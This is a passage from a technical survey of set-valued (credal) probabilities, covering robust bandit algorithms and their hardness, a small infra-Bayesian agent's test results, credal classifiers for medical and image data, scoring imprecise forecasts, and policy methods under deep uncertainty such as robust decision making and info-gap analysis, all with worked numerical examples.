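4. If the vector $w$ for that average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid by adding $ww^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$. If it lies inside, leave the ellipsoid alone.
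5. Go back to step 2.

The learner may never discover the whole subspace. In a problem like the town's, if everyone always drives to the beach, the ellipsoid never grows to include trips to the cinema. The learner loses nothing by missing possibilities the adversary never uses. If people later start going to the cinema in significant numbers, the average falls outside the ellipsoid and the learner enlarges it.

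The regret bound comes from adding up two kinds of block. When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was at least as good as the worst case the learner had allowed for. That worst case is optimistic, since the ellipsoid contains only possibilities close to the truth, with an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ from random noise. The block therefore loses at most about $n\times 1/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$ against the benchmark. When the average falls outside, the block may lose an amount proportional to $n$. But each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of $V$, which measures the ellipsoid's volume, so the number of these blocks grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The total is about

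$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

The best choice for $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of the same order. For a million rounds, the learner would play 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. Blocks of the first kind would each add about 100 to the regret, or 10,000 in all, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Step 2 is the difficult one to compute, because there are infinitely many arms, each with its own worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the worst case as a maximum, which turns the whole search into a single maximisation with only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. Daniel Bienstock had shown in 2016 how to solve such problems in polynomial time to any required accuracy.

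Their second algorithm wastes fewer rounds because it checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as it has enough evidence to update. It also replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that increases gradually, so the learner considers every outcome but gives less weight to those its evidence doesn't support. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million rounds, again before constants and logarithms. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have that limit. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

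### Small changes that make the problem hard

The polynomial-time result depends heavily on the shapes involved. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast learner for all such cases would give fast solutions to a large group of problems that most computer scientists think have none.

| Change to the setting | Result |
|---|---|
| the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
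| the arms form a simplex instead of a ball | still polynomial time |
| the arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The first row matters most for the rest of the theory of credal sets, because imprecise probability usually deals with finite lists of outcomes, such as dry or rain. The set of all probability distributions over such a list is a simplex, and the fast learner doesn't cover this case when the arms form a ball.

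A cube of arms shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose you want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups, a problem known to be NP-hard. Give each point a coordinate between −1 and 1, so that every arm is a position in a cube. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an arm's worst-case reward increases with

$$\sum_{\text{links }ij}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

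You can always move each coordinate to −1 or 1 without lowering this sum. Every link between a −1 and a 1 then contributes 4, so the best arm gives the division with the most links between the two groups. For three points that all link to each other, the maximum is 8, because at most two links can run between the groups. A cube for $n$ points has $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners, so checking every corner quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

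In this example, finding the best arm is hard even if you know the true hypothesis. A fast learner would make it easy, because you could run the learner against a simulated adversary and take the arm it played in a randomly chosen round. With enough rounds, that arm is probably close to the best.

Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In another construction, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of points in a network and has an obvious best arm. The adversary can choose outcomes that fit every group of a given size whose points are all linked to each other. A learner with low regret then has to find such a group, which is also NP-hard.

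These results concern the hardest cases of each problem as its size grows. They don't rule out methods that work well on small problems or typical ones.

### A small working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes what its developers call the first working agent of this kind. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite set of affine measures. At each step, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list, including some that randomise, and follows the one with the highest. With a single measure, it got the same results as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

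The first test of imprecise beliefs has two arms that pay either 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, perhaps under an adversary's control, so past results don't help predict the next one. The robust agent always picks arm 2, even if arm 1 has paid more often so far, because arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4.

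The developers compared the robust agent with Bayesian agents who were certain that the probabilities lay at one corner of the allowed range. A Bayesian agent who believes that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 picks arm 1. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round compared with arm 2. The robust agent picks arm 2 and loses at most 0.3 per round compared with arm 1, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

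This comparison is weak. The developers acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the allowed range would also pick arm 2, since its average of 0.6 beats 0.5. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on a prior that doesn't come from the evidence, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse. It also doesn't test learning, because 0.4 is the most any agent could guarantee, so by the standard of robust bandits the agent has no regret from the first round.

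### The Newcomb simulation

The second test is a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the box that is always full and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

The agent's average winnings are 10 times this probability, plus the $1 it collects when it takes both boxes. Increasing $p$ raises the average winnings when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when the accuracy α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The simulated agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is the best policy in each case.

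This confirms that the program works, but the agent had nothing to learn because it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its calculation also already included the effect of its policy on the prediction. As the developers note, an evidential decision theorist would also take one box, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

### The trap bandit

The third test does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm is better. In a risky world, the better-looking arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The robust agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky, so it assumes the worst about the risk.

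The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. Some are greedy and always take the arm with the highest expected reward. The others use *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
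|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | robust | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | robust | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

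Regret here means how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about the world. The figures are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm and runs of 100 rounds. The trapped arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the safe arm's. A median regret of 9.6 means that the robust agent typically pulled the trapped arm only once.

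The agent avoids the trap by moving to the arm that seems worse, because in a risky world an arm that often gives a reward is probably the trapped one. In a safe world, the same reasoning makes it choose the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It loses 0.4 in each of those rounds, which gives the median loss of 39.6. A greedy Bayesian with the right prior typically loses only 0.4 in total.

The greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior does far worse than the robust agent in mostly risky worlds, but that prior gives a 1 per cent chance to a risky world when 99 per cent of worlds are risky. A prior could be quite inaccurate and still avoid the trap. If $q$ is the probability that the world is risky, choosing the better-looking arm loses an average of 9.6$q$ per round, and choosing the other loses 0.4(1 − $q$). These losses are equal at $q$ = 0.04, so a Bayesian who starts with even odds would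 also begin by avoiding the better-looking arm.

The choice between the robust agent and a Bayesian depends on whether you can tell if the risk is above 4 per cent. If you can, you don't need a credal set. Otherwise, the robust agent may lose you nearly 40 in a safe world, but it protects you from losing hundreds in a risky one.

The agent can handle only a finite list of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. It also works only on problems without states, although the developers say they have begun work on decisions over several steps. It couldn't yet choose a speed for the machine that may break down, because that choice affects what the machine can earn the next day.

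## Do set-valued predictions help machine-learning systems decide?

The agent in the trap bandit started with a set that described its uncertainty about the risk, but a neural network that reads medical scans has to get its set from data. Such a network is a *classifier*, which takes an input and gives each possible label a probability. A *credal classifier* gives a credal set instead, usually as a lower and an upper probability for each label.

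### Treat, leave or refer

Suppose a credal classifier puts the probability $p$ that a patient is ill between 0.2 and 0.6. The loss is 2 for treating a healthy patient, 5 for leaving an ill one untreated, and 1.5 for referring the patient to a specialist, whether or not the patient is ill.

| Option | Expected cost | At $p$ = 0.2 | At $p$ = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat | 2(1 − $p$) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
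| leave | 5$p$ | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| refer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The maximin rule selects referral, even though referral does not have the lowest expected cost at any single value of $p$. Treating has an expected cost below referral's 1.5 whenever $p$ is above 0.25, and leaving the patient untreated does whenever $p$ is below 0.3, so at least one of them always has a lower expected cost than referral. A doctor who minimised expected cost with a single probability would never refer anyone, however little information the classifier had about the patient.

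The referral is weaker support for sets than it seems, because compared with treating, it gains at most 0.1 (if $p$ is 0.2) and loses up to 0.7 (if $p$ is 0.6). Treating the patient would therefore minimise the maximum regret. The decision also depends on the exact ends of the range. If the lower end were 0.26 instead of 0.2, treatment would be the maximin choice, so it matters how the classifier arrives at those ends.

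### Where the range comes from

A probability of 0.4 might mean that 40 per cent of a large group of similar patients turned out to be ill. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains however many patients you study. Or the classifier may have seen hardly any similar patients. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns the model and more data would reduce it. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two photographs. One shows an animal in an ambiguous pose, which some people labelled a dog and others a cat. The other shows a ship standing out of the water in a dock, which confused the network but is plainly a ship. The width of a credal set is meant to show epistemic uncertainty.

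One way to get a set is to start from several priors. Suppose the data contain three patients like this one, one of whom was ill, and each prior counts as two extra patients. The probability of illness is 1/5 if both extra patients are healthy and 3/5 if both are ill, a range of 0.2 to 0.6. With 100 ill patients out of 300, the range would shrink to between 0.331 and 0.338. Credal Bayesian networks apply the same idea to priors over a network's weights.

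Another way is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, which produces a *deep ensemble*. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) takes the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each label. If five networks put the probability of illness at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an ordinary ensemble averages them to 0.4, so the doctor treats the patient. The wrapper keeps the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6, so a doctor who uses maximin refers the patient instead.

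Some networks produce probability intervals directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes credal deep ensembles, in which each member network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each label, and the ensemble combines the members' intervals.

### Decalibration, step by step

Training an ensemble multiplies the cost of training, which is impractical for very large models. Hofman and colleagues get a set from a single trained network. For each label, a network calculates a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. Their method, *decalibration*, changes these scores until the probabilities no longer fit the training data well:

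1. Choose a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.
2. Pick a label and add the same number $t$ to its raw score for every training example.
3. Find the lowest and highest $t$ for which the training labels are still at least $\alpha$ times as likely as they were under the original network. In symbols, if $p_n(t)$ is the probability of the correct label for example $n$ after the change, then
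$$\prod_n \frac{p_n(t)}{p_n(0)}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$
4. For a new input, add each of these two numbers in turn to the label's score. The resulting probabilities are the lower and upper bounds for that label.
5. Repeat for the other labels. The credal set contains every distribution that respects all the bounds.

For example, suppose there are 20 training patients, half of them ill, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the range for a similar new patient is 0.37 to 0.63. With 2,000 training patients, it is 0.487 to 0.513.

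The method needs only the raw scores, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, without retraining it. The method's weakness is that it uses the same two values of $t$ for every input. Suppose the network in the 20-patient example wrongly gives a probability of 0.99 to a scan unlike any it was trained on. The range would be only 0.983 to 0.994, when it should be very wide.

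*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several of the same authors, addresses this with a method called CreWare. It weights each training example by its similarity to the new input, as measured in the network's internal representation. If the weights add up to 20 patients, half of them ill, the range is again 0.37 to 0.63. If they add up to only one patient's worth of evidence, split evenly, the range is 0.07 to 0.93. When Löhr and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted medical images, CreWare's sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, while the sets from other credal methods barely grew. However, the method relies on the network's internal representation to distinguish unusual inputs from the training examples.

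### Measuring the size of a set

With two labels, the obvious measure of size is the width of the interval, which is 0.4 for the patient. With more labels, several measures are possible.

A popular measure, the *entropy difference*, subtracts the smallest entropy in the set from the largest. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split between two labels. For the probability range from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, but for the equally wide range from 0 to 0.4 it is 0.97. It is 1 both for the range from 0.5 to 1 and for complete ignorance.

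The *generalised Hartley measure* uses masses on groups of outcomes, as belief functions do. For the patient's range, the masses are 0.2 on "ill", 0.4 on "healthy" and 0.4 on "ill or healthy". The measure multiplies each mass by the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes in its group, then adds the results. Single labels contribute zero, so the total is 0.4.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* starts from a more general question, which is how far apart two capacities are. It compares their Choquet integrals over a chosen class $F$ of bets and takes the largest difference:

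$$d(\nu,\mu)=\sup_{f\in F}\left|\int f\,d\nu-\int f\,d\mu\right|.$$

To measure a single credal set, you apply this distance to its own lower and upper probabilities. If the bets each pay 1 on some event, the result is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

$$\text{MMI}=\max_A\bigl[\overline P(A)-\underline P(A)\bigr].$$

This *maximum mean imprecision* is 0.4 for the patient. For the football match, it is 1/3, because the probability of a loss ranges from 0 to 1/3.

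Computing this measure or the Hartley measure exactly means checking every group of labels, and there are 1,024 groups for ten labels and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* therefore derives an upper limit on MMI that is easy to calculate. This limit is the missing mass of the single labels' lower probabilities, which is one minus their sum. For the football match, it is 1 − (1/3 + 1/4 + 0) = 5/12, slightly above the exact value.

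### Comparing sets with ensembles

Researchers can't observe epistemic uncertainty directly, so they test whether estimates of it are useful in other tasks. In abstention tests, the classifier skips the inputs it is most uncertain about, and accuracy on the rest should rise. The score is the accuracy averaged over every possible share of skipped inputs. In detection tests, researchers mix familiar inputs with inputs from another source. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

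Comparisons between credal classifiers and their rivals are often unfair because the two use different networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this by applying both approaches to the same predictions. They trained six kinds of Bayesian network and ensemble, ten times each. For each input, they took the four to ten predictions a model produced and compared giving them equal weight with turning them into probability intervals. The table shows average scores for tissue slides from hospitals whose scanners weren't used in training, and for distinguishing images of house numbers from the photographs used in training.

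| Measure of uncertainty | Applied to | Abstention on tissue slides | Detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutual information | weighted predictions | 0.964 | 0.766 |
| Wasserstein distance | weighted predictions | 0.968 | 0.817 |
| entropy difference | credal set | 0.961 | 0.780 |
| generalised Hartley | credal set | 0.968 | 0.830 |
| maximum mean imprecision | credal set | 0.968 | 0.804 |

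Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, and the Wasserstein distance here measures how far the predictions lie from a central one. Neither sets nor weighted predictions do better overall. On abstention, the best measures of each kind are nearly tied. On house numbers, the best set measure leads the best measure for weighted predictions by 0.013, but the best and worst set measures differ by 0.05, so the choice of measure matters more than the choice between a set and weighted predictions.

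*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) describes a credal ensemble called CreDRO. One network is trained on only the hardest half of each batch of examples, another is trained on the whole batch, and the rest are trained on fractions in between. The networks therefore disagree partly because they were trained for different changes in the data. With 20 networks, averaging their predictions gave 96.4 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs, compared with 95.7 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. The credal set did not contribute to that improvement, because the average is a single distribution.

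For detecting photographs from a similar collection, their scores were:

| Training | Average prediction, with mutual information | Credal set, with entropy difference |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ensemble | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| hardest examples emphasised | 0.916 | 0.925 |

The new training and the sets each seem to add about 0.01. But the second column also uses a different measure of uncertainty, so we can't attribute all of that column's gain to the sets. The gain from the training may not be reliable. In Löhr and colleagues' own comparison on the same pair of collections, CreDRO and the plain credal wrapper both scored 0.918, while CreWare scored 0.931.

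CreDRO takes only slightly longer to train than an ordinary ensemble. Training five networks on one graphics processor took 6,568 seconds with CreDRO, compared with 6,260 for ordinary training. Producing the sets for the test images took about 2 seconds, but measuring them by calculating entropy differences took 116.

Decalibration avoids the extra training, but its detection is worse. Hofman and colleagues describe the ensembles' advantage as slight, but the gap was substantial in the later comparison by Löhr and colleagues, where decalibration scored 0.859 and the credal wrapper scored 0.918.

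An interval can also mislead when there is a real change in the data. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the credal deep ensemble, whose members predict their intervals directly, became less accurate on the remaining slides as it skipped more of those with uncertain predictions. A hospital that used the ensemble to decide which slides to send to a specialist would have kept the ones it was more likely to misclassify.

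### A test with real decisions

Detection scores measure whether a set gives a good warning, but not whether acting on it improves the outcome. Löhr and colleagues tested this with a simulated car. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives. A longer route is safe but has a lower average reward. The agents plan from a fixed dataset that may include only a few visits to each hazardous square.

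One agent estimates the crash rates from the records and maximises average reward, which always leads it to take the short route. The second uses the same estimates but tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, a criterion called *conditional value-at-risk*. It still takes the short route if the records contain no crashes, because it then estimates the risk as zero. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 per cent of the time, so five visits to each would produce no crashes about one time in five.

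The third agent applies the same criterion to the worst crash rates in a credal set. A few safe visits don't rule out a substantial risk, so it takes the detour and never crashes. The second agent has the same objective, so comparing the two isolates what the set contributes. But the detour is the right choice under that objective however many records there are, and an agent that always took it would have done equally well. The task therefore doesn't show whether the credal agent would learn to use a short route that was safe.

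Löhr and colleagues also applied their method to corrupted medical images. Its worst losses were no higher than those of the competing methods at every level of corruption, but its average loss was slightly higher when there was little corruption.

### Scoring an imprecise forecast

You can score a set by its *coverage*, the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution, and its *efficiency*, one minus the average width of the intervals. Neither number is enough alone, since a classifier that always answers "between 0 and 1" has perfect coverage and an efficiency of zero. Hofman and colleagues used photographs labelled by many people and treated the split in their answers as the true distribution. On one collection of photographs, decalibration beat the credal wrapper on both measures but was worse at detecting unfamiliar images, so the better method depends on what you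 want the set for.

A single score can reward honesty in ordinary forecasts. Suppose you report a probability $q$ of rain and receive a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. If you believe the probability is 0.3, your expected penalty is lowest when you report 0.3. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that this doesn't hold when the forecast is a set of distributions. They require an honest report to score at least as well as any other under every distribution the forecaster considers possible. The only scoring rules that satisfy this give every forecast the same score.

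A simple case shows why. Someone with no idea whether it will rain considers every probability possible, including 0 and 1. For them, reporting "no idea" must score at least as well as reporting "exactly 0.3", whether or not it rains. But someone who believes the probability is exactly 0.3 must not gain by reporting "no idea". Both requirements can hold only if the two reports score the same when it rains and the same when it doesn't. The same argument applies to any other forecast in place of 0.3.

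A forecaster who follows the maximin rule at least has a definite best report, but the report may reveal very little about what they believe. Under the quadratic penalty, someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.6 would report 0.5, as would someone with no idea, because this limits the expected penalty to 0.25 whatever the true probability.

Singh and colleagues propose involving the person who will use the forecast. After receiving an interval from $l$ to $u$, the user draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, acts on the single probability $l+\lambda(u-l)$, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. The forecaster knows the distribution of $\lambda$ in advance, but not the value that will be drawn.

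Suppose the forecaster believes the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 but reports 0.3 to 0.5, and the payment follows the quadratic penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the user acts on 0.35 instead of the 0.3 that the honest interval would have given. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the user acts on 0.45 instead of 0.5. Each error adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected penalty. Only the honest interval gives the right number for every $\lambda$.

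The scheme needs a decision that responds to small changes in probability. A choice between treating, leaving and referring would not be enough, because many different intervals lead to the same action. The scheme also assumes that forecasters judge each draw as the user does, so that when $\lambda$ is 0.25 they treat 0.3 as their own probability of rain. A forecaster who judged every draw by a probability of 0.4 would do best by reporting exactly 0.4, and the user would never learn that the forecaster's belief was imprecise.

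## How are set-valued probabilities used in policy under deep uncertainty?

Unlike a doctor who uses a credal classifier, policy makers often don't know how serious each mistake would be. Planning for the Colorado River is a typical case of deep uncertainty. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, and the seven states that share the river began to study whether it could meet their needs until 2060. They had no reliable forecast of rainfall or demand, and they disagreed about how much to pay for a secure supply.

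### Testing plans against thousands of futures

The Colorado study used *robust decision making* (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. A conventional analysis settles the probabilities and then ranks the options. RDM starts with the options and looks for the conditions in which they fail:

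1. The parties list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they can't predict, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model in many futures, each with its own values for the uncertain inputs.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy misses its goals.
4. The parties compare what the policies cost and achieve in those futures.
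5. They revise the policies, often by adding measures that start only when certain warning signs appear, and run them again.

The Colorado analysts simulated 23,508 futures, which combined different river flows, six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. In step 3, they found that this goal was in danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Water managers can measure both averages and watch for these conditions.

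The parties then put together four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation. In the model, managers started the next measure on the list when the two main reservoirs and the last five years of flow fell below set levels. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

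RDM has no fixed test of robustness. Analysts often count the futures in which a policy has low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as the best policy for that future. They can also take a set of plausible probability distributions and look for the policy that has the highest expected utility under more of them than any other policy does. Maximin, by contrast, considers only the worst distribution for each policy.

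In an early application, Lempert and David Robalino compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 futures. All of these reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies was robust whether judged by the number of futures in which it had low regret or by minimax regret. But a computer search had picked the futures to be as varied as possible, so the share in which a policy does well isn't the probability that it will do well.

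### Info-gap analysis

*Info-gap analysis*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes the main question as how far your data and models can be wrong while the result is still adequate. If $\tilde u$ is the best estimate of an unknown quantity $u$, the robustness of a design $a$ is

$$\hat h(a)=\max\{h:\ a\text{ is adequate whenever }|u-\tilde u|\le h\}.$$

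Suppose planners estimate that the sea will rise by 0.5 metres, and nobody expects more than 3 metres. An embankment is adequate for any rise up to 0.8 metres. A large barrier is adequate from 0.3 to 3 metres, because it would not be worth its cost for a smaller rise. The embankment remains adequate if the estimate is wrong by up to 0.3 metres, and the barrier only if it is wrong by up to 0.2. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks the embankment higher, even though the barrier is adequate over a range of 2.7 metres and the embankment over only 0.8.

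Sniedovich (2010) argues that this local focus makes the method unfit for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be badly wrong. He also proves that the method's robustness model is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin. In maximin terms, you name a margin $h$ and an opponent picks the worst value within it. You score $h$ if the design is still adequate and nothing if it isn't.

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), a page by a critic of the method, quotes a paper under review that defends info-gap analysis on two grounds. The first is that maximin requires planners to know the worst case, while info-gap analysis is for situations where they don't know how wrong the estimate can be. The second is that planners might not want to design for the worst case even if they knew it. This defence identifies a practical difference in what planners have to supply, but it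 doesn't answer the complaint about locality, because the margin stops growing at each design's first failure. The barrier first fails at 0.3 metres, so it gets no credit for coping with a rise of 2 metres.

Ben-Haim (2012) makes the more modest claim that robust decisions are sometimes good probabilistic bets. In this example, both designs are adequate for a rise between 0.3 and 0.8 metres, so the embankment is more likely than the other design to be adequate only if a rise below 0.3 metres is more probable than one above 0.8 metres. That assumption may be reasonable with a well-tested estimate, but planners under deep uncertainty rarely have one.

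RDM has its own weakness, because the choice of futures can affect the result as much as a choice of probabilities would. If analysts ran futures spread evenly from 0 to 3 metres, the barrier would be adequate in about 90 per cent of them and the embankment in about 27 per cent. If the futures were spread evenly from 0 to 1 metre, the barrier would be adequate in 70 per cent and the embankment in 80 per cent.

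Maximin needs a credal set that limits the probabilities of extreme outcomes. If the set contains every distribution over rises from 0 to 3 metres, each design is certain to fail under some distribution, so maximin can't rank them. Suppose instead that experts put the chance of a rise above 0.8 metres between 0.1 and 0.5, and the chance of a rise below 0.3 metres between 0.05 and 0.2. The lower probability of being adequate is then 0.5 for the embankment and 0.8 for the barrier, so maximin selects the barrier.

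| Approach | What you have to supply | What makes a policy robust |
|---|---|---|
| RDM | a model, a collection of futures and a test of success | it does well in many of the futures |
| info-gap analysis | a best estimate, a measure of distance from it and a minimum acceptable result | it stays acceptable for a large error in the estimate |
| maximin over a credal set | a set of distributions and a utility for each outcome | it has a high expected utility under its worst distribution |

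### Higher stakes, wider sets

Maximin selects the same option if you multiply every gain and loss by a thousand. Brian Hill thinks people can reasonably be more cautious when more is at stake, and his *confidence approach* allows for this. It uses several credal sets, one inside another. You can be more confident that a wider set contains the true distribution, but it is less informative.

In *Climate Change Assessments*, Richard Bradley, Helgeson and Hill apply the approach to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The IPCC gives many of its findings as a range of probabilities with a grade of confidence, from very low to very high. In its fifth report, for example, the IPCC states with medium confidence that *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "very unlikely" to be above 6°C,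 which means a probability of at most 0.1.

The IPCC didn't give a range at high confidence. Bradley and colleagues constructed an illustrative family of sets that fits the published findings, in which the upper limit rises from 0.1 at medium confidence to 0.2 at high confidence. These figures illustrate the method but are not useful for planning a wall today, because the fifth report's physical science volume dates from 2013 and the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

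You work out how much is at stake in the choice and decide how much confidence those stakes call for. You then take the smallest set of probabilities held with that much confidence and apply maximin or another decision rule to it.

Suppose a village and a city must each choose between an ordinary flood wall and a taller one. For simplicity, assume that water overtops the ordinary wall only if climate sensitivity is above 6°C, and that the taller wall always holds. The probabilities come from Bradley and colleagues, and the costs are invented.

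| | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the taller wall | £150,000 | £150 million |
| Damage if water overtops the ordinary wall | £1 million | £1 billion |
| Confidence required | medium | high |
| Highest probability of overtopping | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Highest expected damage | £100,000 | £200 million |
| Choice | ordinary wall | taller wall |

The city's figures are a thousand times the village's, so anyone who used the same probability or credal set for both would make the same choice in both.

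This approach is attractive partly because it separates the scientists' job from the politicians'. Scientists supply the nested sets, while the people affected decide what is at stake and how cautious to be. With a single credal set, a narrow range may reflect either good evidence or a relaxed attitude to ignorance. The approach also requires only a ranking of confidence, which is all the IPCC provides, whereas the smooth and variational models require a numerical weight or penalty for each distribution. Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report some findings at two levels of confidence, so that readers with different stakes can find the range they need.

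Because the choice of set depends on the stakes, it also depends on whether decisions are made separately or together. Suppose a river authority is responsible for 1,000 villages like the one above. If it decides on each wall separately, it builds ordinary walls, but if it treats them as one programme, the stakes are as high as the city's and it builds taller ones. Climate sensitivity is the same for all the villages, so the ordinary walls would all fail together. The authority should therefore treat them as one programme, but the rule for choosing a set doesn't specify how to group decisions.

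Calibration is also a problem, as Bradley and colleagues acknowledge. Different groups of IPCC authors may mean different things by "high confidence", and policy makers may understand it differently again. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC can't implement a later version of the proposal coherently and that trying to could mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend that version as a gradual tidying-up of language the IPCC already uses. Without a shared scale for confidence, the city's planners can't tell whether 0.2 is the right limit for them, and a limit below 0.15 would reverse their choice.

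### Can the evidence support a climate decision?

Seamus Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, calls his conclusions about climate decisions "largely negative". He accepts that greenhouse gases warm the planet but doubts local forecasts, such as the UK Climate Impacts Programme's probabilities for rainfall seventy years ahead. Planners in Oxford who used such a forecast to set flood insurance premiums would be relying on numbers that leave out some sources of error.

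Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against the next day's weather, but climate modellers forecast conditions that nobody has observed. A model that fits the past may not fit a future with much more carbon dioxide. Agreement between models helps, but they can share a mistake. Several models once agreed about the paths of storms outside the tropics, but all of them represented the stratosphere too crudely, and the consensus later collapsed.

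Seamus Bradley suggests putting each model's distribution into a credal set instead of averaging them. This preserves the models' disagreements, but the set may be so wide that it rules out only obviously bad policies. He thinks rationality can't narrow the choice any further, and that this is still better than optimising with false precision. To choose among the remaining policies, he suggests informally checking whether a policy works across many probabilities, can be undone, and can be adapted later.

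For flood defences, adaptability might mean building foundations strong enough to carry a taller wall. Suppose the city in the example can build an ordinary wall on such foundations for an extra £40 million, and raise it for another £130 million if climate sensitivity turns out to exceed 6°C. If the probability of that is 0.2, the expected extra cost is 40 + 0.2 × 130 = £66 million, well below the £150 million for building the taller wall now.

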